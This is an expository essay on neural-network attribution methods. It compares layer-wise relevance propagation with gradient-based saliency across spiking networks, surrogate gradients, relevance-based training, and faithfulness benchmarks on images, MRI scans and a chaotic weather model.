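For attention, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* suggests treating a larger block as a single operation. A rule for the whole block could be independent of the order of multiplications inside it and might not need a separate approximation for the softmax. The paper leaves developing such a rule to future work, and whoever designs it would still have to choose how to divide the block's output among its inputs.

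### A rule for every operation

DynamicLRP instead breaks the network into smaller parts. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) gives rules for 47 basic operations on arrays of numbers, such as addition, multiplication and softmax. Software for training networks already records these operations in a graph to compute derivatives, and DynamicLRP passes relevance along the same graph. Earlier software often needed a modified copy of each type of model.

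The graph was built for gradients, so it sometimes lacks values that relevance rules require. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so the software does not need to store $a$ and $b$ to compute gradients. A relevance rule uses both values to split the sum's relevance between them. Here DynamicLRP postpones the split and continues through the graph until it finds stored values. It then recomputes $a$ and $b$ from those values and completes the split.

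Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 models for images, text and sound, and found rules for all but 25 operations, a coverage of 99.92%. They give the total as 31,465 operations, but their per-model figures add up to 30,865, which gives the same percentage. The 25 missing operations were of two types, both of which they consider easy to add.

Even if the software has a rule for an operation, that rule may not give the right scores. Users can also choose between rules. For a Vision Transformer, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and passed relevance only through the final product in each attention block. For the language model Flan-T5, they switched on the AttnLRP rules.

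Even the rule for addition involves a questionable choice. DynamicLRP divides relevance between the terms of $a + b$ in proportion to their absolute values. Bach and colleagues rejected this split in 2015 because it gives a positive score to a term that lowers the output.

With three terms, the scores also depend on the order of addition. The sum of 5, −3 and 2 is 4. If the network adds 5 and −3 first, their respective scores are 1.25 and 0.75, and the 2 scores 2. If it adds −3 and 2 first, the scores for 5, −3 and 2 are 3.33, 0.40 and 0.27. LRP-0 gives 5, −3 and 2 in either order.

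## Does relevance explain networks with discontinuous units?

In 2015 the developers of LRP claimed that it works even when a network's units jump from one value to another. Most image and language networks have continuous units, so the claim matters most for spiking neural networks, where every unit outputs either 1 or 0. Researchers have since built LRP rules for these networks, and the resulting maps did well in several tests. But the main test did not include gradients taken through the spiking units, so it doesn't show whether relevance explains such networks better than gradients do.

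### Units that fire

A spiking unit adds up its inputs over time. The running sum is its voltage, and part of it leaks away at each step. The unit fires when the voltage crosses a threshold from below, as *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) describes. In discrete time steps $t$, a common version is

$$U[t] = \beta\,U[t-1] + I[t] - \theta\,s[t-1]$$

where $s[t]$ is 1 if $U[t] > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. Here $U$ is the voltage, $I$ is the weighted sum of the incoming spikes, $\beta$ is the fraction of the voltage that survives from one step to the next, and $\theta$ is the threshold. The last term lowers the voltage after a spike.

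Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the unit receives 0.8 at each of two steps. Its voltage is 0.8 after the first step, so it does not fire. After the second step the voltage is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the unit fires. The second input could fall to 0.61 without preventing the spike, so the derivative of the output with respect to that input is zero.

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes the derivative of a binary unit as zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, "so that gradients can never flow". This is a problem for both training and explanation, and the gradient-based solutions were developed for training.

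### Made-up slopes

In the backward pass, the straight-through estimator uses the derivative with respect to the unit's output unchanged as the derivative with respect to its input, as if the step had a slope of 1. Bengio and colleagues examined this heuristic for units that fire at random with a probability given by a sigmoid.

A surrogate gradient replaces the step's derivative with that of a smooth curve. Zimmer, Pellegrini and colleagues (2019), in *Technical report*, used a sigmoid with a scale $\sigma$, which gives the slope

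$$\sigma\,p\,(1 - p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma(U - \theta)}}$$

The forward pass still uses the hard threshold, so the network's predictions don't change. The slope is greatest at the threshold and shrinks on both sides, and a larger $\sigma$ makes the peak higher and narrower.

*Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch, 2023) adapts gradient-based explanations to spiking networks trained by backpropagation. Although a surrogate gradient only has to move the weights in a useful direction during training, the choice of surrogate can determine which input looks most important in an explanation.

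Suppose a network has two units, each with a threshold of 1, and its score is the number of units that fire. Unit A receives an input of 1.05 with a weight of 1, so its voltage is 1.05. Unit B receives an input of 0.75 with a weight of 2, so its voltage is 1.5. Both fire, so the score is 2.

| Slope used for the step | Saliency of A's input | Saliency of B's input |
|---|---|---|
| True derivative | 0 | 0 |
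| Straight-through | 1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid surrogate, $\sigma = 2$ | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Sigmoid surrogate, $\sigma = 10$ | 2.35 | 0.13 |

B's input ranks first with the straight-through estimator and the broad surrogate, but A's input is almost 18 times as important as B's with the narrow surrogate. The network, the input and the prediction are the same in every row, so anyone who publishes such a saliency map needs to report the surrogate.

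Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) point out in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* that the sigmoid surrogate is the exact slope of a single noisy unit's firing probability, with $\sigma$ setting the amount of noise. In a whole network, though, surrogate slopes are generally not the gradient of any function, because the forward pass uses hard spikes and the backward pass uses soft ones.

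This undermines Integrated Gradients, whose scores should add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. Sotero and colleagues measured the discrepancy on small transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Attention in these networks is binary too, so each patch of the image either attends to another patch or does not. They trained three networks with spiking units and three in which only the attention was binary, then explained each network's predictions for 300 images, using a black image as the baseline. With surrogate slopes, the sum of the pixel scores differed from the change in output by a median of 24% in the spiking networks and 27% in those with only binary attention.

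Applying Integrated Gradients to the attention maps removes the attention thresholds from the path. This reduced the error to about 0.01% in the networks without spiking units, but the error was still 6.5% in the spiking ones. The thresholds are therefore a more likely cause of the error than using only 64 integration steps.

The pixel scores still contained useful information. Sotero and colleagues blackened image patches in order from highest to lowest score and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability (lower is better). In the spiking networks, the area was 0.196 for Integrated Gradients and 0.404 for random scores. It was 0.121 for Shapley value sampling, which computes its scores by blackening patches in random orders.

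Sotero and colleagues also proposed a method that needs no derivative. It makes a patch's binary units fire at random, at their usual rate, then gradually restores their normal behaviour. The patch's score is the resulting change in output. The method achieved 0.168 on the same test, and its patch scores add up exactly, but it needs 13,328 forward passes per image. Sotero and colleagues did not test LRP.

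### Relevance through time

Relevance methods for spiking networks also avoid the slope. An early one, from *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022), counts each unit's spikes and multiplies the counts by the transposed weights, layer by layer, back to the input. It doesn't divide by the total input to each unit, so the scores won't necessarily add up to a fixed total.

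Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EventRPG*, extended LRP itself. Within a single time step, a layer's weighted sums are the same as in an ordinary network, so they use the alpha-beta rule there and leave out the bias. The spiking unit needs a new rule because its voltage depends on the past. They write the voltage before any spike as

$$c\,V[t-1] + d\,I[t]$$

where $V[t-1]$ is the previous voltage, $I[t]$ is the present input, and $c$ and $d$ are constants set by the type of unit. When both terms are positive and $\alpha$ is 1, the share of relevance that goes to the previous voltage is

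$$\gamma[t] = \frac{c\,V[t-1]}{c\,V[t-1] + d\,I[t]}$$

The present input keeps the rest. The full rule treats positive and negative terms separately, as the alpha-beta rule does for weighted sums.

The calculation starts at the last time step and works backwards. At each step, the share for the previous voltage joins whatever relevance the unit already has at the earlier step, and the rule divides that total again. At the first step there is no earlier voltage, so all the remaining relevance goes to the input. Every unit therefore passes on exactly as much relevance as it received:

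$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R^{\text{in}}[t] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^{\text{out}}[t]$$

In the example with two inputs of 0.8, the voltage when the unit fires consists of 0.4 from the first step and 0.8 from the second. If the spike has a relevance of 3, LRP gives 1 to the first input and 2 to the second. The first input rightly receives credit even though the unit did not fire when it arrived, because the unit would not have fired later without it. The second input was equally necessary, so the Shapley value would give each input 1.5. LRP gives the second input more only because less of it has leaked away.

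Neither the threshold nor the spike's slope appears in the rule, since LRP skips the spiking step as it skips any other activation function.

Sun and colleagues offer two versions. One keeps a separate map for each time step, and in a sign-language recording the focus of its maps moved from the hand to the arm during the gesture. The other averages over time and is faster, taking 0.07 seconds per map instead of 0.19 on one network. The two versions scored almost the same in their tests.

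### The test on event-camera recordings

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full pictures, and its output suits spiking networks. Sun and colleagues used five datasets of these recordings. N-Caltech101 and CIFAR10-DVS come from ordinary photographs shown on a screen, N-Cars comes from real driving, and DVSGesture and SL-Animals show hand gestures and sign language.

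To test a map, they used it as a mask, so that parts of the input with low scores fade, and ran the network again. They describe their two measures in words, as average changes in the output. The usual formulas, with $Y_i$ for the class's output on the full input $i$ and $O_i$ for its output on the masked one, are

$$\text{drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

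Average drop is the mean percentage by which the output falls, counting any rise as zero. Average increase is the percentage of inputs for which the output rises. A good map should have a high average increase and a low average drop.

The main competitors were Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of one layer, weighting each by the average derivative of the class score with respect to that map. Grad-CAM++ weights the derivatives differently. The test also included the Spike Activation Map from *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021). This method uses no gradients and highlights units that fire in quick succession.

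The table gives average increase first and average drop second. The relevance columns are for the version that keeps time steps separate.

| Data set | Relevance, traced to the input | Relevance, last layer only | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Spike Activation Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-Caltech101 | 34.2 / 4.2 | 34.2 / 5.8 | 12.0 / 41.7 | 24.8 / 10.3 | 0.9 / 22.3 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 9.5 / 20.0 | 8.4 / 23.5 | 8.3 / 22.2 | 6.2 / 26.3 | 1.2 / 46.8 |
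| N-Cars | 22.8 / 6.8 | 15.7 / 23.8 | 21.8 / 17.7 | 26.0 / 5.4 | 5.2 / 5.9 |
| DVSGesture | 21.2 / 14.0 | 7.8 / 30.0 | 0.4 / 67.1 | 8.0 / 10.4 | 8.3 / 10.8 |
| SL-Animals | 22.3 / 20.8 | 10.9 / 41.0 | 0.8 / 81.4 | 11.8 / 22.2 | 20.6 / 8.2 |

Relevance traced to the input scored better than Grad-CAM on both measures in all five datasets. Compared with Grad-CAM++, it scored better on both measures in three datasets and worse on both in N-Cars, with mixed results in DVSGesture. Sun and colleagues suggest that N-Cars is harder for relevance because its only classes are "car" and "background", and a background recording often has no particular object to find.

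These numbers don't settle the 2015 claim, because Grad-CAM barely involves the discontinuous units. Sun and colleagues computed the maps at the features just before the last fully connected layer. If the class score is the weighted sum from that layer, its derivative with respect to those features is the layer's weights, and backpropagation doesn't have to pass through any spiking units. They do not say how they differentiated the score or whether they used a surrogate. They also did not test a plain gradient saliency map, which would have required backpropagating through every spiking layer.

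The fairest comparison in the table is between Grad-CAM++ and relevance at the same last layer. Relevance did better on both measures for the two collections made from photographs and worse on both for the other three. Sun and colleagues also tested a variant that weights the layer's feature maps by their relevance, much as Grad-CAM weights them by derivatives. It beat Grad-CAM++ on both measures for CIFAR10-DVS and for both gesture collections, with 13.1 and 6.4 on DVSGesture and 26.5 and 10.7 on SL-Animals, but lost on both for N-Caltech101 and N-Cars. Which method does better at this layer therefore depends on how relevance is turned into a map. The table still lacks a comparison with a surrogate-gradient map traced to the input.

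In the mask test, a map that kept the whole input would have a drop of zero, so broad maps can get a low drop without identifying what mattered, although they would also get a low increase. Kim and Panda's Spike Activation Map, which doesn't depend on the class the user wants to explain, had the lowest drop on SL-Animals.

Sun and colleagues built their relevance maps mainly to create better training data, by deleting or mixing events in the regions the network relied on. This raised accuracy on N-Caltech101 from 75.7% to 85.6%. The maps clearly found useful regions, but Sun and colleagues did not test a version guided by surrogate gradients for comparison.

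### Training a network with relevance

Weber, Berend and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training Through Layer-Wise Feedback Propagation*, went further and replaced the training gradient with relevance. Their method starts with a reward at each output unit, which is positive if the output helped and negative if it did harm. The epsilon rule passes the reward back, and each weight changes by

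$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\frac{|w_{ij}|\,a_i}{z_j}\,r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward that reached unit $j$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate (the small constant $\varepsilon$ is left out). With LRP-0 and a suitable reward, they prove that this update equals gradient descent in a ReLU network, except that each step is scaled by the size of the weight. This follows from the same cancellation that makes LRP-0 equal to gradient times input. The equality does not hold for step units, so training them tests whether the signal contains anything useful.

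In ordinary networks, the test failed at first. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

| Activation function | Trained with relevance | Trained with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| Tanh | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| Sigmoid | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Step | 10.0% | 16.0% |

Weber and colleagues suspected that step units were becoming permanently inactive. A unit that outputs zero gets no reward and passes none on, so once it outputs zero for every input, it stays inactive. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the number of inactive units did rise quickly during the first few iterations. Adding a little noise to the activations during training largely prevented this and greatly improved accuracy, though training then took 300 to 400 passes through the data.

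The sigmoid fails because its output is positive even when its pre-activation $z_j$ is negative. If a unit with a negative $z_j$ gets a positive reward, its output should rise, but dividing by $z_j$ reverses the update and lowers the output. Weber and colleagues therefore require an activation function that never turns a positive pre-activation into a negative output or a negative pre-activation into a positive output. The function doesn't have to be continuous, but the sign condition excludes some smooth functions, including the sigmoid.

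Spiking networks trained well with relevance, even without added noise. Weber and colleagues think this is because the units build up voltage over time and so are less likely to stop firing permanently. On handwritten digits, the best accuracy with relevance was slightly below that with surrogate gradients, while training with the true gradient failed. On CIFAR-10, two larger spiking networks did better with relevance than with surrogate gradients after a few passes through the data.

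This is the best evidence that relevance carries information through a discontinuous unit, but it is indirect evidence about explanations. Training averages the signal over thousands of examples, so it can succeed even if the scores for any one prediction are very inaccurate.

### How close the unit was to not firing

In the example with units A and B, LRP-0 gives each input a relevance of 1 if the weighted sum excludes the threshold. Removing either input lowers the score by 1, so the relevances correctly measure contributions, and they don't depend on the choice of surrogate. But they don't show whether a unit fired easily or only barely. A would stop firing if its input fell by 5%, while B's input would have to fall by a third.

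Moving the threshold into the sum as a bias doesn't solve this, because the scores then depend on the distance to the threshold through the exploding ratio described earlier. A narrow surrogate gives A the higher score, but the scores depend on $\sigma$. The simplest remedy is to report the relevance together with the margin $U - \theta$, which the forward pass has already computed. Relevance also misses units just below the threshold, because a silent unit receives no relevance even if a slightly stronger input would make it fire and change the prediction.

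Another approach is to find inputs that are enough to guarantee the prediction. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) translates a binary spiking network into logical statements and uses automated solvers to find such sets of pixels for handwritten digits. The thresholds are part of the logic, so no slope or ratio is needed. The method guarantees that an explanation contains no completely irrelevant pixel. The paper shows that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can include such pixels.

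Some networks that don't spike also have discontinuities, and in these, relevance and gradients are often closer than the 2015 claim suggests. Quantised networks, for example, round their signals to save memory. When signals are rounded to whole numbers, the straight-through estimator treats the slope as 1. LRP-0's output-to-input ratio is also close to 1 for large signals, such as 1.002 at 50.9, so the two methods nearly agree unless the signal is small compared with the rounding step. At 0.4, which rounds to 0, LRP-0's ratio is 0 but the straight-through slope is still 1.

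Some sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal signals into a large set of features, use a unit that outputs its pre-activation $z$ when $z$ is above a threshold and 0 when it is below. Above the threshold, the unit's slope and its ratio of output to input are both 1, so gradient times input and LRP-0 give the same result for it. If the threshold is 1 and $z$ is 1.05, neither method shows that decreasing $z$ by 0.1 would lower the output by 1.05, to 0.

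Mixture-of-experts models are also discontinuous, because a router scores several subnetworks, called experts, and runs only the $k$ with the highest scores. Suppose $k$ is 1, the two best experts score 2.00 and 1.99, and the first adds 3 to the output while the second would subtract 3. The derivative describes the effect of changes too small to switch experts, and LRP distributes the first expert's contribution of 3 among the inputs. Neither shows that a change of just over 0.01 in the router's scores would turn that contribution into −3.

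## Which is more faithful in tests on images and simulated systems?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) beat gradient saliency in the first large test on images. But the methods differed in several ways, so the test doesn't show that LRP won because it avoids derivatives. Ancona and colleagues later compared the derivative with LRP's output-to-input ratio, keeping almost everything else equal. LRP had no advantage on ReLU networks and did worse with two smooth activation functions.

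### Removing the most important regions first

A common way to test a heatmap is to destroy parts of the image in order of their heatmap scores and watch how the network's output changes. In 2015, Samek and colleagues proposed a version called region perturbation, which divides the image into small squares and replaces them with noise one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring square, an order known as "most relevant first". If the prediction depends on the highest-scoring squares, the class score should fall quickly.

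The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises how fast the score falls:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} \left(S(x^{(0)}) - S(x^{(k)})\right)\right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC is better.

Suppose a linear model scores an image with three regions, each described by a single number:

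$$S = 3 + x_1 + 4x_2 - 6x_3$$

At $(8, 1, 0.5)$ the score is 12, and the regions contribute 8, 4 and −3. The table shows what happens when we set the regions to zero in different orders.

| Ranking | Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 12, 4, 0, 3 | 7.25 |
| Signed derivative | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 12, 8, 0, 3 | 6.25 |
| Size of the derivative | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 12, 15, 11, 3 | 1.75 |
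| Random (average) | All orders | 12, 9, 6, 3 | 4.5 |

Gradient saliency, which ranks inputs by the size of the derivative, does worse than a random order here, even though the derivatives are exact and the model has no kinks or jumps. It fails because it ranks $x_3$ first, although $x_3$ counts against the class and removing it raises the score.

The test can also remove the least relevant regions first. With a good map, the score should then stay high for as long as possible, so a lower AOPC is better. For the contribution ranking, this order is $x_3, x_2, x_1$, and the score rises to 15 before it falls. Samek and colleagues used only the most-relevant-first order, because they cared about the most relevant regions and not how a map sorts the rest.

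### The first large comparison

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places, and from ILSVRC2012, the image set of the 2012 ImageNet contest. One network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes, and another classified the ImageNet images. For each image, they explained the predicted class and then replaced the 100 top-ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, which changed 15.7% of the image. They repeated the replacement ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

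LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then gradient saliency. Deconvolution is an older method that sets negative values of the backward signal to zero at each ReLU. LRP's epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule.

Gradient saliency did worse than a random order on SUN397 but better on MIT Places, at least for the first replacements, even though the network was the same. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images lay outside the range of the network's training images, where its gradients are less meaningful. They didn't test this explanation separately.

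All five researchers had co-written the paper that introduced LRP. To reduce the risk of favouring it, they used other people's networks unchanged and kept LRP's settings from the earlier paper instead of tuning them. They also argued that the test does not inherently favour LRP, because it uses only the order of the regions and not the conservation of relevance.

A bigger problem is that the comparison used a weak form of the gradient. Samek and colleagues reduced the derivatives for each pixel to an unsigned norm and did not multiply them by the pixel's value, whereas LRP keeps the sign and uses the value. In the linear example, restoring the sign raises the gradient's AOPC from 1.75 to 6.25, and multiplying by the input raises it to 7.25. LRP-0 would rank the regions in that example in the same order as gradient times input, so none of the gap between LRP-0 and the unsigned gradient comes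 from avoiding derivatives.

The proper control would have been gradient times input. On ReLU networks it equals LRP-0 if the denominator includes the bias, so the epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$ is closely related to it. One of the LRP variants in the test used $\varepsilon = 0.01$, although it left out the bias. Some of LRP's success may therefore have come from a method that is nearly a gradient method.

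Samek and colleagues themselves wrote that gradient saliency "targets a slightly different problem" from the one their test measures. The result is good evidence that an unsigned gradient is a poor guide to which regions a prediction depends on, but it supports few conclusions about derivatives in general.

### Changing only the slope

Ancona and colleagues left gradient saliency out of their comparison because it takes absolute values, which hide negative evidence. They compared gradient times input with the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out. Gradient times input and the epsilon rule both keep the sign and multiply by the input. They differ only in that gradient times input uses the slope $f'(z)$ at each unit, while the epsilon rule uses the ratio $f(z)/z$.

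Their test is based on a property called Sensitivity-n. An explanation has this property if, for every set $A$ of $n$ inputs, the scores in the set add up to the effect of removing the whole set:

$$\sum_{i \in A} R_i = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } x_i = 0 \text{ for all } i \in A)$$

For $n = 1$, this is the definition of leave-one-out. When $n$ equals the total number of inputs, it is completeness with a zero baseline.

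A nonlinear network can make these requirements incompatible. For $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 1), removing either input alone changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires scores of (0, 0). Removing both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

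They therefore measured how close each method comes to it, using the correlations described earlier between a set's total score and the effect of removing that set. The sets ranged from a single input to about 80% of the inputs. Correlation ignores scale, so a map whose scores are all ten times too large gets the same correlation as a correct one.

| Activation function | Epsilon rule compared with gradient times input |
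|---|---|
| ReLU | The same scores |
| Tanh | Gradient times input is closer to leave-one-out on a fully connected network |
| Sigmoid | The epsilon rule fails |
| Softplus | The epsilon rule fails |

The epsilon rule doesn't need derivatives, but it breaks down with the sigmoid and softplus because these functions are not zero at zero. Both have a derivative everywhere, so the method that needs derivatives works. This is close to the opposite of what the 2015 ranking seems to suggest.

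However, the result covers only one LRP rule. Ancona and colleagues did not test the alpha-beta or gamma rules, which give smoother maps on deep networks. The comparison of the four activation functions also used small networks that classify handwritten digits.

Leave-one-out was the best method for very small sets, as it must be for $n = 1$, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for studying the joint effects of many inputs. On Inception V3, a large network for photographs, all four backpropagation methods were poor at predicting whether a set of pixels raised or lowered the score, which limits the benefit of keeping the sign.

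### Benchmarks with known answers

Another way to test explanations is to design the task so that the important inputs are known in advance. In 2022, Arras and co-workers published CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures of simple objects and questions about them. If a question asks for the colour of the small sphere, the evidence should lie on that sphere. The picture generator records where each object is, so researchers can measure how much of a heatmap falls on the relevant object without removing any pixels.

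The known answer describes the task, but a network may solve the task differently, perhaps by using a shadow or a neighbouring object. A faithful map would then score lower for showing this. An unfaithful map could also score well. On a similar task, Sixt and Landgraf examined positive-only LRP maps that looked the same for a right and a wrong answer. Those maps could still score well because they highlighted the correct object.

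Mamalakis and co-workers built a benchmark for regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity. Higgs and colleagues explain that its true function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so each input's contribution is known by construction. Tests on the benchmark confirmed that sensitivities and contributions are different quantities. But such a function has no interactions between inputs, and those cause most disagreements over how to share credit.

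### A chaotic system with known derivatives

Higgs and colleagues used a system that does have interactions, the Lorenz-63 model from weather research:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \frac{8}{3}z$$

The state $(x, y, z)$ traces a butterfly-shaped path with two lobes. Small changes in the state have little effect on the near future within a lobe, but between the lobes they can determine which lobe the system enters next.

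They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance on test data. They then used the equations to compute the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present one, and built three references from them.

| Reference computed from the equations | Methods it is meant for |
|---|---|
| Derivative | Gradient saliency (with its sign) |
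| Derivative times the current state | Gradient times input, LRP |
| Derivative averaged along a path from a baseline | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

The first two references differ clearly near the centre of the butterfly. Gradient saliency is highest there because the future is very sensitive to $x$ and $y$. But $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, so gradient times input gives them low scores. Both results are correct, as with the two investments at the start.

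Higgs and colleagues compared the methods at 500 points. Each group of methods agreed best with its own reference. The sizes of the scores from gradient times input, the epsilon and gamma rules, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference meant for another group. The signs of the scores were less informative because the equations largely fix them. They agreed with the matching reference in 90% to 100% of cases and with another one in 65% to 76%.

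The choice of LRP rule mattered greatly. Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with the epsilon and gamma rules but only 0.68 with the positive-only rule, even though the study's maps used that rule in only one layer and the epsilon rule elsewhere. Weather often depends on a balance of opposing effects, and the positive-only rule discards one side of it. Gradient saliency was almost uncorrelated with gradient times input and all the LRP rules, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02.

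These results don't show whether LRP is more or less faithful than gradients. The reference for LRP has the same formula as gradient times input, so an LRP rule scores well if it resembles gradient times input. A rule that divided the prediction in a different but equally defensible way would score lower.

The references also describe the physical system rather than the network. Gradient saliency is the exact derivative of the network, so where it differs from the true derivative, the network has learned the wrong slope. For most methods, this disagreement was greatest inside the lobes, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still predict well. Comparing explanations with the physics helps find such errors, but a faithful explanation of a mistaken network should disagree with the physics.

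### Current networks

The 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 photographs and eight networks, but it tested LRP only in the form of AttnLRP and on only one network, the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. The released AttnLRP software had no suitable rules for the other transformers' attention layers, and a standard LRP program could not run on any of the eight networks because each contained a type of layer it did not support. The benchmark therefore doesn't compare LRP with gradients on a convolutional network, the setting of the 2015 claim.

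On ViT-B/16 the results were as follows.

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher) | Faithfulness estimate (higher) | Max-sensitivity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | −0.027 | −0.050 | 2.69 |
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | −0.019 | −0.083 | 3.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | −0.004 | −0.034 | 0.70 |
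| AttnLRP | 0.83 | −0.009 | −0.025 | 0.93 |

The pointing game counts how often the map's highest point falls inside the box around the object. A random point falls inside it 61% of the time. Max-sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. AttnLRP did clearly better than gradient saliency and gradient times input on both measures, but so did SmoothGrad, which only averages gradients. Neither measure tests faithfulness directly. A network may rely on the background, so a faithful map could have its highest point outside the box. The network's true dependence on the image may also change abruptly, in which case a faithful map would too.

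The two faithfulness scores compare a map with the changes in output when pixels change. The correlation score resembles Sensitivity-n with $n = 224$. It ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and networks, while the values for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. The eleven methods that ran on every network, which exclude AttnLRP, did not differ significantly in a statistical test ($p = 0.57$).

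This may partly reflect the settings. Each image had 50,176 pixels, so each set of 224 pixels covered less than 0.5% of the image, and Nishankar and colleagues used only 20 sets per image. They limit their conclusion to this configuration.

They also converted all scores to absolute values before the evaluation, so a region that counts against the class looks the same as one that supports it. This removes one of the advantages LRP had in the 2015 test and may have pushed the faithfulness scores of every signed method towards zero.

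### When removal creates unnatural images

Replacing squares with noise produces pictures unlike any in the network's training data. The score may then fall because important evidence is gone, or because the noise itself disrupts the network. Samek and colleagues chose random values because they regarded a region as relevant if changing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. But their comparison used only this kind of replacement, so the size of LRP's lead may depend on it.

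*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the replacement matters. The study used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's attention, so it needs no replacement value.

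The table shows the area under the network's confidence curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients position by position. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights.

| Replacement | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dark value | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
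| Extreme bright value | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how image patches are replaced. The evidence for the top two methods is weaker than this suggests, since they only swap places and their confidence intervals overlap. The replacement had a clearer effect on how far the methods beat a random order. With extreme dark patches, HiResCAM did no better than random and the best method was only 0.009 ahead, whereas with attention masking the best methods were 0.176 ahead. The dark patches apparently disturbed the network so much that the order in which they were added hardly mattered.

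The study has only 116 test scans and includes neither LRP nor plain gradients, and its network was right 57% of the time. The study still shows that a poor choice of replacement can hide differences between explanation methods.

In one of several responses to the criticism, Hooker and co-workers removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trained a new network on the result, so that the gaps would be familiar to it. Poolpol and colleagues report that several explanation methods did little better than random rankings in that test. But the maps explain the original network, and the new one may learn to use clues that the original ignored. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on how much information remains in the image.

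A later method, ROAD, keeps the original network and replaces the removed pixels with more natural values. Attention masking avoids substitute values, but it works only in transformers.

The difficulty is greater in weather data, because temperature, pressure and wind depend on one another, so changing one alone gives a state that could not occur. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically connected groups of variables together. They raise a similar objection to tests of stability. A small change in the input has a large effect near a tipping point, so an explanation that changes abruptly there may be right.

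### When the scores disagree

Different removal tests can rank the same methods differently, so more natural images would not solve every problem. A deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, where a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse order, if both use the same replacement for missing pixels.

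In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) applied both tests to 3,000 ImageNet pictures for each network. Some of the results for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 follow.

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
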